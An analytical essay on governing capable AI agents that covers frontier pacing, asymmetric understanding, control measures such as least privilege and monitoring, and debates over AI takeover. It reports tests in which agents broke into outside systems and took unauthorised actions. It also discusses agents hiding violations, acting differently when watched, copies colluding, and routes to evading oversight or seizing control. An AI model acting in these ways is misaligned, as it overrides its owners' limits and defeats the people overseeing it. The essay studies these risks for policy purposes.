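If institutions cannot correct errors faster, developers could slow down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI can improve AI.

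Under the proposed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on the next one. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

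Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delays ASI (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on an uncertain forecast, but this explanation is convincing as long as successive AI models are close in ability.

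Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Lifland wants an early pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

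A waiting period could be useful even if it hardly changes when superintelligence arrives, because it gives people time to examine each model before that model helps build another. Its usefulness depends on how long the examination takes. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery in three days, but only after releasing the update to the public. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar investigation would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

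## What changes when the managed system can plan

A waiting period gives investigators time to study an AI model, but their findings are useful only if they stay true once people are using the model. Whether they do depends on how the model responds to being managed.

| System | Response to management | What managers have relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | None | Trial results, which stay valid |
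| Bacteria | They evolve, without foresight | Laboratory tests and the theory of natural selection |
| People, firms and states | They anticipate rules and plan around them | A rough idea of what people want, and the ability to ask |
| AI agents | They may anticipate rules, for reasons nobody can read | Still in dispute |

The rows are not ranked by danger, since resistant bacteria kill more than a million people a year while most firms obey most laws. The last row covers only AI agents, meaning systems that people have authorised to act for them. It excludes a program that sorts X-rays, because such a program does not plan around the hospital that bought it.

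### Asymmetric understanding

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, as when the seller of a used car knows the gearbox is failing and the buyer does not. But both know what a gearbox is, so the buyer can hire a mechanic or insist on a warranty.

Brunnermeier thinks AI could create a deeper problem, which he calls asymmetric understanding. One side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other side's best account of the first keeps going wrong. The argument has four steps:

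1. Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, from which the models learn the categories people think in. A central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions can all be part of that training.
2. Further training can produce strategies that no person has written down.
3. Engineers can record every number inside a model, but they usually cannot turn that record into a reliable account of why it made a complex decision.
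4. An agent adapts to its situation, so rules of thumb based on its past behaviour may fail.

The fourth step is what separates an AI agent from aspirin.

Brunnermeier's main example is a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it helped win the game. They later worked out why the move was good, which ended the asymmetry on that question. Asymmetric understanding can therefore be temporary, and it always concerns particular questions.

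A Go player who understands an opponent's move too late can lose the game. Brunnermeier worries that, similarly, traders' AI agents might arrange risks so that a central bank has to rescue the traders, and that officials might recognise the trap only afterwards.

An erratic system is not an example of asymmetric understanding, because it does not understand people either. People also have private and local knowledge, like that of Hayek's shipper, that no model has access to. Brunnermeier calls his policy proposals speculative and says he is preparing for an extreme scenario. In her coverage of the Jackson Hole meeting for Reuters, Ann Saphir reported that central bankers found the paper useful for framing the debate but were more concerned about immediate problems.

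### Why the economist's usual remedy may fail

The Lucas critique is that people change their behaviour when policy changes, and economists usually address it by modelling the aims behind that behaviour. For example, an economist might have predicted the rush to sell under China's circuit breaker by imagining her own fear of being unable to sell once trading halted.

Suppose AI agents did most of the trading instead. To make the same prediction, the economist would need to know whether anything in the agents corresponds to the fear of being trapped. The answer is somewhere in the network's weights, but she can't translate it into terms she can use. Even if she could, the answer might change, because an agent's behaviour can vary with its instructions, its next round of training and whether it expects to be watched. Brunnermeier also expects AI agents to adapt to announced policies faster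 and more thoroughly than people do.

He slightly overstates the problem when he concludes that the usual remedy is unavailable. The economist could put the agents in a simulated market and test the new rule on them a thousand times, which nobody could have done with Chinese investors. But the agents might recognise the test, their owners might refuse to share them, and the results would apply only to the versions she tested. Brunnermeier accepts that such studies are possible but warns against assuming that their results will hold under a new policy.

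He mainly recommends writing simpler rules, which depend less on interpreting the agents. Regulators often limit a bank's value at risk, which might be defined as the loss it should exceed on no more than one day in 100. An agent told to maximise returns within that limit could make a bet that earns $6 million on 995 days in 1,000 and loses $1 billion on the other five. The bet is profitable on average, and its losses are too rare to count towards value at risk. The agent could choose it simply by following its instructions, without intending to deceive anyone.

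A limit on how much the bank can borrow would restrict the size of such bets even if nobody found them. It would also prevent some safe and useful lending, and Brunnermeier describes blunt rules as a retreat. He thinks authorities who want to be unpredictable will have to use real randomness, because AI agents would learn any hidden pattern.

### Agents that exceeded their limits in tests

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the limits of an internal test and broken into another company's systems. The following month, the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) disclosed that agents in some of the institute's tests had taken unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

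Neither report shows how often agents do such things in ordinary use. For their tests, both organisations had weakened or switched off some of the usual safeguards. AISI saw only a few events, found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and could not be sure when the agents knew that their actions were real.

The agents were also pursuing tasks that people had given them. The reports are therefore good evidence that agents can plan around a restriction to reach an assigned goal, but weak evidence that they have secret goals of their own.

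### How people manage other planners

The best reply to Brunnermeier is that people already manage other people, who can plan and whose minds they cannot read. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan asks whether people are any easier to explain or align than AI. He also doubts that the contest will be between people and AI, since both sides may consist of people using AI.

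Rajan points out that people in finance already have ways to deal with borrowers they don't understand. A lender who holds $10 million in cash as collateral for a $10 million loan does not need to know how the borrower makes decisions. Supervisors limit how much firms can borrow, and competition prevents any one firm from becoming indispensable.

Other institutions use similar methods. Courts punish fraud. Banks divide powers by having one employee enter a large payment and another approve it. They limit access by not giving every cashier the combination to the vault. No court can reliably punish states, so states rely more on inspections, alliances and the threat of retaliation.

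These methods sometimes fail. Nick Leeson's hidden trades destroyed Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, in 1995, and the methods that states use did not prevent two world wars. Still, most employees do not steal, and most firms survive the ones who do. This record is a better precedent for AI agents than aspirin is, because employees and states can plan, but how far it applies depends on why the controls work.

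An auditor can often catch an embezzler because they have similar abilities and she can imagine how she would steal the money herself. Firms and states can do far more than any individual, but they consist of people who can refuse an order, leak a document or testify in court. A firm staffed by AI agents might have nobody inside who would do any of these things.

Regulators can use AI too, and Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors should always have a more capable model than any that companies release. They would then need a reason to trust that model, and the law offers limited help. The legal scholar Noam Kolt writes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that human agents have a duty to disclose important facts they know to the people they work for, but that finding out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific problem.

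Employees and employers also need each other. Staff need wages, firms need customers, and everyone needs food and a habitable planet. An AI system needs electricity and hardware, which for now only people can supply. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues that under current law people and AI systems could face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, though both would gain from peace. It proposes giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides profit from continued trade.

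This could work when trading with people is worth more to an AI system than taking what it wants. Suppose trade is worth $10 million a year to the system, and each year there is a 5% chance that the trade will end for some unrelated reason. The expected total is $10 million divided by 0.05, or $200 million, so the system gains by taking what it wants instead only if that is worth more than $200 million. A more capable system might be able to take more and need people less, so the arrangement might fail when people most needed it. The proposal also depends on AI systems having lasting goals of their own.

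### Punishment and copying

A trader who breaks a limit risks losing a career or going to prison. Brunnermeier points out that an AI agent has no career or legal liability. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) studied punishment in a simulated society of AI agents. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. When sanctioned agents offended again, half the time they did so within about an hour of game time.

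This is weak evidence about AI agents in general, because Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an agent can respond to penalties without feeling fear, as long as it pursues a goal. A delivery agent, for instance, would have reason to avoid a penalty that stopped its deliveries, but it could do so either by obeying the rule or by hiding the violation.

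*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible punishments, such as confiscating an agent's assets, modifying it or destroying it, and describes the difficulties of designing them. As an alternative, it considers building agents that treat the law as binding even when nobody would punish them. That would be better if it worked, but someone would have to find out whether an agent had really accepted the law or only behaved as if it had.

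Courts can still punish the people and companies that run AI agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes another part of its simulated society in which a human operator was responsible for the cheating. Fines and lawsuits therefore carry over fairly well when an agent has an owner who can control it and pay for the damage.

Dividing power among several decision-makers is a weaker safeguard when they are all copies of one AI model. Suppose a large payment needs approval from three people, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being dishonest. If their honesty is independent, the chance that all three are dishonest is 1 in 8,000. If the approvers are instead copies of one model, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model has a fault that makes it approve fraudulent payments, the chance that all three have the fault is still 1 in 20.

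Using models from different companies would help. Rajan and Brunnermeier cite research suggesting that differences between AI systems make coordination harder. Rajan also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses, though this did not really test honesty. It is unclear how independent the models' faults are, since companies train them on much of the same writing.

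An AI agent with access to its own weights and enough computing power could run many copies of itself, gaining accomplices far faster than a dishonest employee could recruit and train them. Copying helps managers too, because once they find a fault in one copy, they know what to look for in the others.

### Control without trust

The controls that carry over best do not depend on the agent's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor build their case on such controls in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend the security practice of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. An agent that books business trips could have a $2,000 limit on its payment card and no access to the payroll. Monitors could watch for unusual behaviour, and designers could make important actions reversible.

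Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because reviewers who have to approve too much stop checking. Brunnermeier adds that an attentive reviewer is little better than an inattentive one if she cannot understand the action.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem". They point out that testers can examine a model's internals, and that progress in AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself. They also expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has done well at less important work. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

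This filter should remove systems that are careless or take instructions too literally. It protects less against a system that behaves well until it has more access. For that case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on detection and on defences outside the AI system, such as secure infrastructure.

The incident at AISI partly supports them. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, and their investigation has found no real-world harm from it. But the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded and only human vigilance stopped them.

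The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, because they give people time to find better ones. It doubts that they would work against systems far more capable than people. It compares the problem to that of spy agencies, which have excellent computer security but still check whether their own staff are working for another country. Ordinary email users don't need to check their spam filter in this way, because it isn't planning to act against them.

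Least privilege also limits what an agent can do for its owner. An agent that maintains a company's software must be able to change it, and one that helps design the next AI model needs access to research its developer would hate to lose. Each new permission makes the agent more useful and increases the damage it could do. If an agent needs broad access, its owner has more reason to care about its aims.

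Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends partly on their view that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project answers that the best forecasters of each generation have outdone those of the last, so there is no reason to think progress will stop at the current human record. That is a good objection to a fixed human limit, but it does not show how much room for improvement is left, and the group concedes that in forecasting there may not be much.

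### Whether complexity limits what an AI could do

Dean Ball is confident for a different reason in his 2026 essay *2023*, named after the year he first worked out its argument. He expects AI to become more intelligent than people, probably within a decade, but thinks an AI system trying to take over the world would fail even if nobody had built AI-specific safeguards against it.

Ball borrows Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to learn the result of some processes is to let them run. Ball argues that if a dry planet were about to get rain, no intelligence, however great, could say exactly where every river and lake would be in 50 years. Economies, cells and ecosystems have the same problem, so learning about them takes experiments, which need time and money.

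Much knowledge is also secret or unwritten. Ball's example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose staff collectively know how to make advanced chips although no single employee does. An AI system would therefore have to raise capital, cope with unpredictable systems, discover hidden knowledge and get past human oversight. Ball is confident because of the combination of these obstacles.

If the obstacles were independent and the system had an even chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all four would be about 6%. But they are probably not independent, because money can buy secrets and a talent for deception helps with both raising money and evading oversight. If overcoming one obstacle guaranteed overcoming the rest, the chance would be 50%.

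*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball on Substack, accepts that perfect prediction is impossible but considers it the wrong standard. It argues that people reshape economies and ecosystems without being able to predict them, and that an AI system would only need to do this better than its opponents. The reply also notes that secrets leak. At least eight spies passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

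Damaging a complex system takes even less foresight than running one. The crews that overfished the northern cod could not predict how the stock would change, and the officials who released the rosy wolf snail on Moorea did not need to understand the island's ecology to damage it.

The Substack reply also relies on speed. If 10,000 copies of an AI each think ten times as fast as a person, together they do 100,000 days, or about 274 years, of thinking in one day. But this is total effort, and each copy gets only ten days of consecutive thought. Thinking also cannot speed up an experiment that has to run for 18 months. Ball's argument holds up well here, and it is a strong objection to stories in which an AI invents revolutionary technology overnight.

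It is less convincing against a slower loss of control, in which an AI system uses ordinary politics, business and persuasion over several years. Ball expects developers to "muddle through" aligning AI, improving their methods as they go. The Substack reply objects that this works only while people can recover from each failure, and they may not know in advance which model will be capable enough to stop them from correcting it.

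Ball acknowledges this worry. He imagines a future model that much of America's infrastructure depends on, and a successor whose training data includes evidence of that dependence. He says nobody knows how much harder alignment would be in that case. By then, people would also have given AI much of the money, knowledge and access that Ball expects it to struggle to obtain.
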